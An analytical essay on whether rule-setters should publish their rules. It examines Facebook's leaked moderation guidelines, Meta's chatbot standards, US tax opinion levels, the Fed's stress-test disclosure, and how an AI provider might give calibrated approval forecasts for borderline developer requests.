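The media scholar Tarleton Gillespie objected to the secrecy. In an essay that Data & Society republished, he wrote that the real revelation was that the documents "had to be leaked". A small team inside one company was deciding what counted as obscene, racist or artistic, and the public could not discuss its criteria. Gillespie's objection concerns who should make these decisions, so it would hold even if Bickert was right about workarounds. He also conceded that no guidelines this detailed could look good in public.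 Avoiding embarrassment is therefore a second motive for secrecy, separate from preventing abuse.

In April 2018 Facebook published its internal enforcement guidelines. Bickert (2018), in *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, wrote that the company did this so people would understand where it drew the line and outside experts could suggest improvements. She said the public standards now "closely mirror" the internal ones. The rules did not change. For example, Facebook had already been allowing photos of women protesting topless but had never told users about the exception. Facebook also began to let people appeal when it removed an individual post for nudity, hate speech or graphic violence.

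The announcement did not mention workarounds. On a press call that November, Bickert said that people "will always find new ways to try to get around our rules", and gave this as a reason to keep the rules up to date and consult outside experts (Facebook, 2018). Eighteen months earlier, she had given the same problem as a reason for not publishing everything.

### What stayed hidden after 2018

Facebook's published guidelines still left out a great deal. In December 2018 The New York Times reported on more than 1,400 pages of the company's rulebooks, leaked by an employee who thought it had too much power and too little oversight. According to the Benton Institute's *Inside Facebook’s Secret Rulebook for Global Political Speech*, the newspaper found "numerous gaps, biases and outright errors". Moderators had removed mainstream political speech in some countries and left extremist language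 up in others.

Another leak reached the Guardian in 2021. It was a rulebook of more than 300 pages, dated December 2020, and ThePrint's *Facebook’s internal guidelines let users ‘call for death of public figures’* summarises the newspaper's findings. The public policy told users that Facebook removed severe attacks on public figures, as well as certain attacks that tagged the person directly. The internal version defined who counted as a public figure:

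- any politician, however junior, including candidates
- any journalist employed to write or speak publicly
- anyone with more than 100,000 followers on social media
- anyone aged 13 or over whose name had appeared in the headline, subtitle or preview of at least five news articles in two years

It also allowed users to call for a public figure's death, provided they did not deliberately expose the person to the remark.

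If Facebook wanted to prevent gaming, it made an odd choice of what to hide. It had published the part of the rule about tags, even though an abuser can easily leave out a tag. The part it hid depended on how many headlines mention the victim, which an abuser can't easily change. Someone who knew the five-article threshold could at most use it to choose a target. But a person who had been in the news a few times had no way of knowing that Facebook now gave them less protection from abuse.

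The most disputed secret was Facebook's list of "dangerous individuals and organizations." Facebook restricted what users could say about the people and groups on the list but would not name them. In October 2021 The Intercept published the list, which had more than 4,000 entries, and the internal guidance for moderators in its article *Revealed*. The guidance divided the names into three tiers. Users could not praise Tier 1 groups even for peaceful activities. They could praise the non-violent actions of Tier 2 groups, mostly armed rebels, and could discuss Tier 3 groups as they liked.

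Facebook had copied nearly 1,000 names into the top tier from a US government sanctions list, so hardly anyone could have guessed that the tier included the Iran Tractor Manufacturing Company and a British aid organisation. The guidance allowed users to say that a listed person "is not a threat, relevant, or worthy of attention", but forbade them to say they "stand behind" someone they thought Facebook had listed wrongly.

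Brian Fishman, who ran the policy, told The Intercept that this was "an adversarial space" and that secrecy helped prevent groups from getting around the rules. Facebook also said publication could endanger its employees, but gave the reporters no information about any specific threat. The danger to staff could be a good argument for secrecy, but the evasion argument is weaker. Facebook barred listed groups from having accounts, so an active group would probably learn it was listed when its pages disappeared. Some of the names also came from the US sanctions list, which anyone could already read.

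Ordinary users knew the least about the rules. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reports that some Oromo users said they could not even mention the name of the Oromo Liberation Army, an armed group in Ethiopia that was on the list. Yet Facebook had classed the group as a "violent non-state actor" (Tier 2), so its guidance allowed people to name the group and even praise its peaceful activities. Either moderators were deleting posts that the guidance allowed or users were avoiding writing them, and users couldn't tell which while the list and guidance were secret.

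### The Oversight Board asks for clearer rules

Facebook created the Oversight Board to hear appeals against its moderation decisions. The board's rulings on individual posts are binding, but its policy recommendations are not. Meta (Facebook's parent company, renamed in October 2021) promises to answer the recommendations within 60 days, according to its *Oversight Board recommendations*.

In an early case about a post quoting the Nazi propagandist Joseph Goebbels, the Oversight Board found Facebook's policy on dangerous individuals too unclear for users. It recommended that Facebook align its public definitions with its internal ones, and that it publish its list of names or at least some examples. The Board later recorded the first recommendation as implemented and the second as "declined after feasibility assessment".

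It is less certain how much users gained from the new definitions. Facebook (2021) told the Board that in June it had published definitions and examples of "praise", "substantive support" and "representation". Four months later, The Intercept described the public guidelines as having limited examples and no definitions. The accounts conflict, unless the reporters meant that the public definitions fell well short of the internal ones.

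In a second case, Facebook lost one of its secret rules. Instagram, which Facebook owns, had removed a post about the imprisonment of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the Kurdistan Workers' Party. An internal instruction from 2017 allowed users to discuss the conditions in which people like him were held, but Facebook had "misplaced" it, so moderators did not know it existed. Users couldn't point out the mistake because they had never seen the instruction either. Facebook agreed to restore the instruction within two weeks, retrain its moderators and check whether it had lost any other guidance. It also promised to tell users that they could discuss human rights abuses against members of listed groups.

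Facebook replied that it was still assessing the tradeoffs of publishing the list. It said disclosure might put staff at risk and make it harder to "stay ahead of adversarial shifts". In a later case about a shared Al Jazeera post, the Oversight Board asked for public criteria for "neutral discussion", "reporting" and "condemnation", the exceptions journalists needed most.

When the Oversight Board asked for aggregate figures about the list, Meta objected that people might misinterpret them without seeing the list, which it still refused to publish. SMEX, a digital rights organisation, called the reply "completely inadequate". A later tracker from the Board marks the recommendation to publish the names as "No further action".

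### Did evasion rise?

Bickert's argument about workarounds implies that people will evade a rule more often once they can read it. Neither the accounts of these leaks nor her announcement of the 2018 publication includes measurements of evasion before and after the rules became public. This evidence therefore neither directly supports nor refutes the main factual claim behind the secrecy.

The closest figures come from the enforcement report that Facebook discussed on its November 2018 press call. The report covered October 2017 to September 2018, and Facebook published its guidelines near the middle of that period. The share of hate speech that Facebook found before any user reported it had risen from 24% to 52%, and the share for graphic violence from 72% to 97%. These increases don't show that publication did no harm, because Facebook was improving its detection software at the same time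 and the percentages leave out posts that neither the software nor users caught.

Counts of removed posts are an even less reliable measure of the effect of publishing the rules. Facebook removed 9.4 million pieces of terrorist content in the second quarter of 2018, when it published the guidelines. It attributed the number to new software that had been clearing out old posts, though the timing alone could suggest that terrorists had rushed to exploit the rules.

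A better test would use random samples of what users actually see. Reviewers could estimate how common a forbidden kind of post was before and after its rule became public, then compare that change with the change for a similar rule that stayed secret. They would also need to count posts rewritten to barely comply with the rule, which a count of violations would miss. Facebook already used sampling to estimate how much forbidden content people saw, so it had much of what this test would require.

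Facebook kept the guidelines public after 2018, and in 2021 a spokesperson said it intended to publish more of its internal documents over time. This is weak evidence that publication did not cause a surge in evasion, which would have given Facebook a reason to reverse course. However, Facebook may also have kept the rulebook public because withdrawing it would have been embarrassing.

### Reducing reach near the line

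On the same 2018 call, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking the rules, and that this "seems to be true regardless of where we set our policy lines". Keeping the rules secret does not address this problem. If he was right, a stricter rule would not help much either, because posts just inside the new line would become the most popular.

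His remedy was to leave the line in place and show borderline posts to fewer people. Some invented figures illustrate the idea:

| Type of post | Views without the remedy | Share of views Facebook allows | Views with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the line | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |
| Halfway to the line | 2,000 | 40% | 800 |
| Just inside the line | 4,000 | 10% | 400 |

Someone who wants attention does best by posting as close to the line as possible, unless Facebook reduces the views of such posts enough to outweigh their extra engagement. That person then does better by staying well away from the line. If Facebook only halved the views of posts just inside the line, they would still get 2,000, more than any other type.

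Zuckerberg gave no figures on the call, and his claim was about the people who read posts, so it doesn't show that the people who wrote them were deliberately aiming for the line. But the remedy doesn't depend on the writers' motives, and it works even if everybody knows exactly where the line is. It also reduces the effect of small errors of judgment. A post slightly nearer the line loses some of its audience, whereas under a simple ban it could go from full reach to none.

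To limit the reach of posts that come close to breaking a rule, Facebook has to score how close each one is, and that score is another proxy that people may learn to game. Users whose posts break no rule may also never find out that the company has limited their audience. News reports about atrocities can resemble the violent material Facebook wants fewer people to see, so a carelessly designed score would limit their reach too. An AI provider could try something similar by giving less detailed help with requests near a line, but it would need to tell users when it did so, or a developer might mistake a deliberately limited answer for the best the model could do.

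### Meta's leaked rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set out the behaviour staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. According to the Reuters report as carried by Global News, the standards permitted chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

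The earlier manuals covered posts that users wrote. Evelyn Douek, a law professor who studies how technology companies regulate speech, pointed out that a platform letting a user post something troubling is different from the platform producing it itself. She was puzzled that Meta had accepted some of the material, including a passage on race and intelligence, according to Stanford Law School's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids* (2025).

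The workaround argument also applies poorly to this document. Publishing a prohibition may help someone get around it, but the passages that caused the outcry were permissions. A parent who read them could have kept a child away from the chatbot or complained to Meta. A company may have better reason to withhold other parts of such a document, such as detailed examples of forbidden answers.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and said it had removed the passages about flirting and romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them earlier that month. Internal review had let those passages through. Meta later changed its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance (The Decoder, 2025). Markey (2025), a US senator, wrote to Meta asking for a copy of the standards and urging it to stop minors from using its chatbots until it could show they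 would be safe.

Others wanted such documents to be published routinely. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, could understand why Meta had kept the standards confidential but found it frustrating, because documents like this are some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems will behave.

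## How do tax authorities and bank supervisors answer borderline questions?

American tax lawyers have estimated the odds in borderline cases for decades. A company unsure whether it can claim a tax benefit can buy a written opinion that rates its position on a scale of named confidence levels, and the rating can affect its penalties and accounts. Bank supervisors have tended to be less explicit. Until recently, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept parts of its yearly test of large banks secret so that banks could not prepare for it too precisely.

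### The ladder of tax opinions

| Level | Rough chance that a court would agree | Source of the figure | What the level is good for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable basis | 20–30% | Lawyers' convention | Avoids the main penalty if the taxpayer discloses the position |
| Substantial authority | About 40% | Lawyers' convention | Avoids the main penalty without disclosure |
| More likely than not | Over 50% | Treasury regulations | Lets a company count the benefit in its accounts |
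| Should | 65–85% | Raskolnikov, on legal practice | Usual minimum for a public company's planned deal |
| Will | 85–95% | Raskolnikov, on legal practice | Near certainty |

The main penalty for a large understatement of tax is 20% of the unpaid amount. Suppose a company claims a tax saving of $1 million and a court rejects the claim. If the company had substantial authority for its position, it owes the $1 million plus interest. If it had only a reasonable basis, it also owes a $200,000 penalty, unless it disclosed the position on its return. A taxpayer can therefore avoid the penalty even if its position was more likely to fail than succeed, although the rules for tax shelters are stricter. Similarly, an AI provider could allow some doubtful uses only if the developer discloses them.

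Accounting rules use the ladder differently. A company can count a tax benefit only if it would more likely than not survive examination by an authority that knew all the facts. The company then records the largest amount it has a better-than-even chance of keeping. Suppose it claims $10 million and estimates a 30% chance of keeping it all, a 25% chance of keeping $8 million and a 45% chance of keeping $4 million. It records $8 million, because it has a 55% chance of keeping at least that much, and holds the other $2 million in reserve.

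Lawsky, in *Probably?*, argues that these percentages express an adviser's belief about what a court would do, not a success rate, since nobody can litigate the same transaction a hundred times. Raskolnikov offers a way to turn the belief into something like a frequency. An adviser can imagine asking a hundred experts how much of a company's assets counts as "substantially all". The chance of success would be the share of experts whose threshold the company had met.

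Treasury rules forbid tax advisers from considering the chance that nobody will audit a return, so an opinion covers legal uncertainty but not the risk of detection. Private advisers write the opinions and decide which level of confidence a case has reached, while the tax authority defines some of the levels.

### What a "should" opinion was worth

Energy Transfer's $33 billion merger with the Williams Companies, which it abandoned in 2016, depended on one of these levels of opinion. The deal could close only if Energy Transfer's own law firm, Latham & Watkins, gave an opinion that a transfer of Williams's assets "should" be tax-free.

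The plan also required Energy Transfer to pay about $6 billion for a fixed number of shares in a new company. Energy prices then fell, and by spring 2016 those shares were worth about $2 billion. Latham's lawyers feared that the tax authority would treat the other $4 billion as a taxable payment for the assets, and they declined to give the opinion. The Delaware court had to decide whether Latham had acted in good faith, and its ruling did not settle what tax the deal would have incurred.

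By then Energy Transfer wanted to escape a deal that had become very expensive, so a refusal suited it. The contract had turned a graded estimate into a pass-or-fail threshold. Raising the adviser's estimate from 60% to 66% would have saved the merger, though no one can estimate legal odds that finely. An AI provider's "70% likely" would become a failing grade in the same way if investors or insurers refused to back any product below 75%.

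### Ten years to define "substantial"

In 2004 Congress imposed harsh tax treatment on American companies that moved their legal home abroad, often to cut their tax bills. It spared companies with "substantial business activities" in the new country but did not define the phrase. Raskolnikov writes that the Internal Revenue Service and the Treasury needed ten years and three attempts to define it.

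Their first version, in 2006, listed several factors to weigh and added examples and a safe harbour. A company qualified automatically if about a tenth of its group's employees, assets and sales were in the new country. In 2009 officials removed the examples and the safe harbour because they thought companies could satisfy it with moves that defeated the law's purpose, which left a list of factors with no explanation. In 2012 they replaced the factors with a requirement that 25% of the group's employees, pay, assets and income be in the new country, and they made that rule final in 2015.

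The vague middle version did not stop companies from leaving. Aon, a large insurance broker, moved its legal home from Chicago to London in 2012, shortly before the 25% rule appeared. The 25% rule largely closed this route, since few American multinationals have a quarter of their business in any one foreign country. Companies turned to mergers with foreign firms, where a different test applied, based on how much of the merged company the American firm's old shareholders owned. Medtronic, a medical device maker, moved to Ireland this way in 2015.

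This history is weak evidence about the effects of clarity, because officials changed both how strict the test was and how clear it was. The 10% and 25% lines were both clear, but they had very different effects. The 25% line does show that a bright line can be hard to game. A company can't cheaply move a quarter of its staff and assets to Ireland, so companies that still wanted to leave had to look for another rule to use.

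### How silence makes advisers more permissive

When an authority doesn't clarify a vague phrase, advisers assign probabilities to it themselves. Raskolnikov expects that lawyers will tend to settle on a common reading, which makes them feel more certain although the law is as unclear as before. Raskolnikov also expects clients to press for opinions that demand less of them, and an adviser who refuses may lose the work to one who agrees. Because nobody pushes for a stricter reading, the accepted one becomes steadily more permissive.

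Suppose, for illustration, that the minimum share of assets a court would treat as "substantially all" is normally distributed, with a mean of 60% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Clients who want an opinion that gives them an 84% chance of meeting the threshold would have to transfer 70% of their assets, 10 points more than the best guess.

| Stage | Advisers' best guess | Advisers' spread | Transfer that earns an "84%" opinion | Actual chance of success |
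|---|---|---|---|---|
| The law is new | 60% | 10 points | 70% | 84% |
| Advisers agree with one another | 60% | 5 points | 65% | 69% |
| Clients have pushed the reading down | 55% | 5 points | 60% | 50% |

By the last stage, a client with a "should" opinion has an even chance of losing. This can happen without any adviser lying, because each relies on what the others accept.

The authority can stop the drift by clarifying the law or by announcing that the question is still open. The announcement takes very little effort and would widen the advisers' spread again. Lawsky gives another reason the announcement might work, which is that if taxpayers dislike uncertainty, making tax law more predictable could reduce compliance. That conflicts with Raskolnikov's simulations, in which greater certainty usually increased compliance.

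The ratchet is an argument from professional experience and incentives, not a measured trend. Lawyers' need to protect their reputations works against it, as does the Treasury's regulation of how they reach their conclusions. Lawsky defends that regulation partly as a check on overconfidence. Developers who share advice about an AI company's usage policy in online forums face no such check. If nobody from the company corrects them, they can soon conclude that a use is allowed because the company has never blocked it.

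### Asking before acting

A company can ask the authority directly instead of relying on its advisers' guesses. The two best-known American procedures are the IRS's private letter ruling and the no-action letter from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator. In a no-action letter, SEC staff say they would not recommend enforcement against a plan described to them.

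| | Private letter ruling | No-action letter |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks | A taxpayer, usually through an adviser | A company or fund, usually through its lawyers |
| What it costs | A fee of roughly $40,000 for a large taxpayer, plus advisers' bills and months of waiting | Lawyers' bills and waiting |
| Whom it binds | The IRS, towards that taxpayer, if the stated facts are complete and true | Nobody formally, since the Commission or a private investor could still sue |

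Both agencies publish their answers, and rulings are published without the taxpayer's name. Other taxpayers can't cite a ruling as precedent, but their advisers read it closely. Procedures like these can also produce general guidance. In 1977 the IRS announced that, when giving rulings, it would treat a transfer of at least 90% of a company's net assets and 70% of its gross assets as meeting the "substantially all" requirement. Anyone could aim for those figures without asking for a ruling.

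Few taxpayers request advance rulings. In *Resolving Legal Uncertainty* (2009), the legal scholar Yehonathan Givati argued that fees and delays only partly explain this. A request guarantees that the authority will examine an issue that an audit might miss. It also puts the issue before specialists at headquarters, who are more likely than an ordinary auditor to notice weaknesses in the taxpayer's position.

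Suppose a tax position would save a company $1 million, has a 60% chance of being right and has a 10% chance of being audited. If the company files without asking for a ruling, it loses the saving only if the position is audited and found wrong, a 4% chance, so its expected saving is $960,000. If it asks first, and officials are as likely as a court to agree, its expected saving is $600,000 minus the fee. The company probably has substantial authority for the position, so it wouldn't owe a penalty even if it filed without asking and lost. If an audit were certain, the expected saving before the fee would be $600,000 either way, and a ruling might be worth the fee because the company would learn of a refusal before spending money on the deal.

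AI providers can influence whether developers ask borderline questions, including through their customer vetting programmes. If a provider's software checks every request, developers are in nearly the same position as a taxpayer who is certain to be audited, so they reveal less by asking. They would stop asking if the provider treated each question as a reason to watch their account more closely.

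### A partly secret exam for banks

The Fed's stress test determines how much capital a large bank needs to survive a severe recession. Each year officials invent a recession and use 21 models to project every tested bank's income and losses over nine quarters. Since 2020 the results have helped set each bank's "stress capital buffer", which is roughly the projected fall in its capital ratio plus a year of planned dividends. If a bank's capital would fall from 12% of its risk-weighted assets to 9%, and its dividends come to 0.5%, its buffer is 3.5%. A bank with $500 billion of such assets needs another $5 billion of capital for each percentage point of buffer, so it has a strong reason to study the models.

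The stress test models were never completely secret. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) describes how, from 2019, officials published some information about each model's structure and the main variables behind its results, but not the full details. Officials also timed the test so that banks could not adjust their balance sheets to suit it. Banks learned the details of the hypothetical recession by mid-February, but the main test applied to their balance sheets as of the previous 31 December.

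Hiding the Fed's model from banks can prevent gaming, but it can also discourage useful lending. Suppose a type of property loan would lose 8% of its value in a real recession, but the Fed's model predicts 5%. A bank that can see the model will be tempted to buy these loans and hold too little capital against them. Now suppose loans to sound small businesses would lose 5%, but a bank that can't see the model fears it will predict 10%. The bank may turn those businesses away.

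Leitner and Williams (2023) analyse this tradeoff in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*. A regulator can keep its model secret and make the test easier, so that banks are willing to make good loans. Even then, Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may be best, for instance if banks have a large appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little damage. An earlier account of the work, published under the same title in 2020, describes a case in which failing the test does a bank little harm. A regulator with a secret model then has to set a very high pass mark to restrain risky investment, but this also discourages sound lending.

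The 2020 account also warns about worked examples. The Fed had begun to show how its models treated some hypothetical loan portfolios. Banks might choose similar portfolios because they knew how the Fed would score them, and a shock to those assets would then hit many banks together. An AI provider that publishes three approved designs should likewise expect many copies. That is welcome if the designs are safe, but a flaw in one would spread widely.

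### The Fed publishes its models

In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would open its stress test models to public comment, and banking groups sued it the same month. In a statement carried by Finadium's *Fed discloses stress test models and consults on transparency*, they said the secret test broke administrative law and that flawed models had made credit scarcer and more expensive. The two sides paused the lawsuit the following May, when the Fed agreed to disclose its models. In October 2025 it released documentation of the models' equations, coefficients and assumptions, the reasons for its choices, and the alternatives.

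Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, complained of "unreasonable year-over-year volatility" in the old programme and said it had no meaningful appeals process, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2025). In its proposal, the Federal Reserve also said the changes could let banks plan their capital and perhaps lend more, help outside experts find mistakes in the models, and give the public more confidence that the results were fair.

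Officials also conceded in the proposal that disclosure would make gaming easier, and that banks might copy the Fed's models and neglect their own. If all the banks relied on one model, they could all take on the risks it missed. Officials judged that the benefits outweighed these drawbacks.

Governor Michael Barr cast the only vote against the Fed's proposal to disclose its models. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, Barr (2025) objected that the proposal included no estimate of how much gaming would reduce capital. He expected banks to buy assets whose risks the models understated and to put on temporary hedges that they could not maintain in a crisis. He also pointed out that the Fed could not "un-disclose" the models if disclosure went badly.

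Barr also predicted a ratchet. Banks would object to every assumption that raised their capital requirements and ignore those that were too generous, so years of consultation would weaken the test. Raskolnikov attributes the drift to the authority's silence, while Barr attributes it to consultation. In both cases, it happens because the people with most to gain from a lenient reading do most of the talking. An authority that consults therefore needs someone whose job is to look for errors that favour the industry.

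Barr calculated that changes to three groups of models would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. That increase would have come from new modelling choices, not from publishing the models, and the Fed expected changes to its revenue model to offset most of it. Barr doubted that the offset would last. Banks were already gaming the tests when the models were still partly secret, and the proposal cites work from 2019 and 2020 on how they behaved.

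The Fed's proposal kept some surprise in the stress test. It moved the main balance-sheet date earlier, to 30 September, so that banks would still see each year's recession scenario only after that date had passed. It also let officials choose any date in a full year, instead of a five-month window, for the part of the test that applies a sudden market shock to trading positions. Even knowing the models, banks would not know which date officials would choose for those positions, so it would be harder to look safe for just a few weeks.

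In February 2026 the Fed froze banks' capital buffers at their existing levels until 2027, when it expected to have models that took account of public comments. It ran the 2026 stress test mostly on the 2025 models. Barr dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), calling this the stagnation he had predicted.

The Fed approved the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (Bao, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that the Fed will ask for comments every year on its scenarios and on any important change to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two most recent results. It expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their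 overall level. Barr again cast the only vote against. Because of the freeze, the new process has not yet set any bank's buffer, so it is too early to know whether the gaming he fears will follow.

Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the advocacy group Better Markets, told reporters that the Fed should stop using its stress test to set capital requirements. He would keep the test as a flexible way to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions. It is easier to justify surprising banks in such a test, because a bank that does badly has to answer questions before it faces a penalty.

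## Can an AI gatekeeper give an honest probability for a borderline case?

An AI provider that tells a developer a borderline case has a 70% chance of approval is predicting its own decision, whereas a tax adviser who rates a position at 70% is predicting a court's. The provider knows how it decided many similar cases, so it should be able to forecast better than the adviser, but it can also make its forecast look accurate by deciding the case to match.

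### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose the developer of the website scanner receives a message giving the risk as 30%. The 30% could be the chance that a careful reviewer would find a policy violation, that the provider would act against the tool, or that somebody would use the tool to do harm. The invented figures below show how much these probabilities can differ.

| Version of the tool | Careful reviewer finds a violation | Provider blocks the tool | Tool causes harm |
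|---|---|---|---|
| Checks who owns each site, but its requests are full of words such as "exploit" | 5% | 60% | 1% |
| Only asks customers to tick a box, and uses bland wording | 60% | 10% | 15% |
| Runs working attack code on the developer's own test site, under a policy that bans such code on any live site | 95% | 90% | 1% |

A crude filter blocks the first tool by mistake and misses the second. The third clearly breaks an overinclusive rule but endangers nobody.

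From an honest 10%, the developer of the second tool would learn that the provider probably won't notice the violation, which is unhelpful. A provider can avoid this by forecasting what a careful reviewer would decide after seeing the whole design. Tax advisers must similarly ignore the odds of an audit.

Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters that give each reply one score for the probability that it is harmful and another for how severe the harm would be. In the guide's sample output, a reply scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. A related Google service blocks content based on probability alone. Its guide, *Safety settings*, explains that "The robot punched me" might be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", though many people would consider the second more severe. Both scores describe the text, so neither estimates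 the chance that somebody will get hurt.

### How to check a forecast

A provider's forecasts are calibrated if about 70% of the cases it rates 70% likely to be allowed are in fact allowed, and the same holds for every other probability it gives.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of a set of forecasts. For each case, take the difference between the forecast p and the outcome y, where y is 1 if the provider allows the tool and 0 if it refuses. Then square the differences and average them over all n cases:

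Brier score = (1/n) × Σ(p − y)²

Lower scores are better, and a perfect forecaster scores 0. Suppose the provider rates ten tools at 70% and allows seven. Each allowed tool contributes (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and each refused one contributes (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, so the score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. A forecaster who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25.

That is a small improvement, even though the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because the provider gave every tool the same number. Suppose the provider instead rated five tools at 100% and the other five at 40%. If it then allowed all of the first five and two of the others, its forecasts would still be perfectly calibrated, but its score would drop to 0.12. A useful forecaster therefore has to be calibrated and able to tell cases apart.

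Ten cases are too few to check either quality. If the true chance were 50%, the provider would still allow seven or more tools out of ten about 17% of the time. With a hundred cases, a true chance of 70% would produce between 61 and 79 approvals about 95% of the time, which is enough to expose a badly wrong forecast. Few providers would have a hundred cases rated at exactly 70%, so researchers usually group nearby forecasts. They compare the average forecast in each group with the actual frequency, then average the gaps to get the "expected calibration error".

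*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) examines language models that screen the requests and replies of other models. These filters typically write out a verdict such as "unsafe" without directly reporting a probability for each possible verdict, so a provider has to derive those probabilities and then test them.

### What the number is worth to a developer

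Suppose building the scanner costs 40 and brings in 100 if the provider allows it. If the chance of approval is p, the developer's expected gain is 100p − 40, so building makes sense when p is above 40%. At 70% the developer can expect to gain 30 on average, and at 30% to lose 10.

Suppose half of all scanners have an 80% chance of approval and half have a 20% chance, but developers can't tell which kind they have. Each developer sees an overall chance of 50% and builds, for an average gain of 10. If the provider tells them the odds, those at 80% build and gain 40 on average, while those at 20% don't build and spend nothing. The average gain across all developers doubles to 20, even though the provider approves no more designs than before.

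A cautious legal department might prefer to forecast a 30% chance of approval when the true figure is 50%, because nobody complains about an unexpected approval. The developer would then drop a project with an expected gain of 10, and the provider would never discover the mistake because it would never review the finished tool. Records of completed cases therefore miss some of the harm done by overly pessimistic forecasts. A provider would have to review some abandoned designs to find that harm.

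### A provider can make its own forecasts come true

Unlike a weather forecaster, a provider can make its own predictions come true. If it tells ten developers that each has a 70% chance of being allowed, it can draw lots and allow seven of them, and it would be perfectly calibrated without having looked at any of their designs. It could score even better by telling ten other developers that they have no chance and refusing them all, which would give it a perfect Brier score of 0 for that group.

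Advance notice of a refusal is still useful to a developer, who can stop spending money on the project. But a provider can predict its refusals accurately and still apply its policy incorrectly. The forecast may also influence reviewers without their intending it. A reviewer who knows that a colleague promised a 70% chance of approval may be more willing to approve a doubtful design.

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the general problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because publishing them could change the outcome. In the 1950s other scholars proved that a forecast could influence events and still be calibrated. Perdomo shows that an algorithm can find such forecasts efficiently, even when the outcome responds to the forecast in sudden jumps, though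 the algorithm may have to randomise.

Perdomo also shows that good calibration doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts. In one example, the chance of an event depends on the forecast. It is one percentage point higher than the forecast for forecasts up to 50%, and one point lower for forecasts above that. A forecaster who randomly alternates between 50% and a number just above it is almost perfectly calibrated, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. Forecasting 0% or 100% would reduce the error to 0.01, because the outcome would then match the forecast 99% of the time.

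The provider therefore needs to compare its forecasts with the judgment of people it doesn't control. Independent reviewers could judge a random sample of cases without seeing the forecast or the provider's decision. If they agree that about 70% of the designs given a 70% chance of complying with the policy do comply, the forecasts at that level are well calibrated against the reviewers' judgment.

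Appeals are a check that needs fewer resources, and European law has created bodies that hear them for social media. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It hears disputes over posts that a platform left up as well as posts it removed. The platforms don't control its rulings, though it started with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board. RTÉ reports that it decided more than 10,000 disputes in the year to March 2026.

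Success rates on appeal don't measure how often refusals are wrong, because the people who appeal are not a random sample of those refused. Suppose a provider refuses 1,000 tools, 100 of them wrongly. If 80 of the wrongly refused developers appeal, along with 120 correctly refused developers, an appeals body that makes no mistakes will overturn 40% of the decisions it reviews, although only 10% of all refusals were wrong.

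Overturn rates vary widely with the appeal route and the type of case. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the EU reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested through the platforms' own procedures. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). More than three quarters of the Centre's first 1,500 rulings went against the platforms, but some of these did not rest on finding the platform's decision incorrect, according to Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*. To check its calibration, a provider should use random samples as well as appeals.

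### When good forecasts are supposed to fail

Forecasts of harm need a different test. If the provider warns that a scanner is 15% likely to help a criminal, the developer may add ownership checks that cut the risk to 2%. The warning then looks far too pessimistic, even though it prompted the checks.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe the opposite danger in medicine. In their hypothetical example, a hospital uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients should receive radiotherapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst prospects, so the hospital stops treating them, but those tumours respond best to radiation. The patients die sooner, and the prediction looks better than ever. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated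 both before and after doctors start using it has not changed patients' outcomes, so it is useless for deciding on treatment.

That result applies to a forecast of harm, which is meant to change what happens. A forecast of how a reviewer would judge a fixed design should stay accurate after the developer reads it, so the result doesn't apply there. This is another reason to keep the three probabilities separate.

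### How a published score changes what people submit

Machine-learning researchers use the term "performative prediction" for cases where a prediction changes what it predicts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which somebody trains a model, people respond to it, and the data change. The paper includes both attacks on a filter and honest attempts to earn a better decision, because in both cases people look for the smallest change that will alter the result.

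Suppose a provider correctly gives each of 100 scanners a 70% chance that careful reviewers will allow it, and gives 50 others a 30% chance because they don't check who owns the sites they scan. The second group's developers learn the reason and redesign their tools. If they add a real ownership check that makes their tools as good as the first group's, reviewers will allow 70% of all 150, and the forecast will stay calibrated. If they only add a tick-box that raises their score to 70% without improving the tools, reviewers will still allow just 30% of them. The true rate for all 150 will then be (70 + 15) / 150, or about 57%, which understates how often reviewers allow the honest developers' tools.

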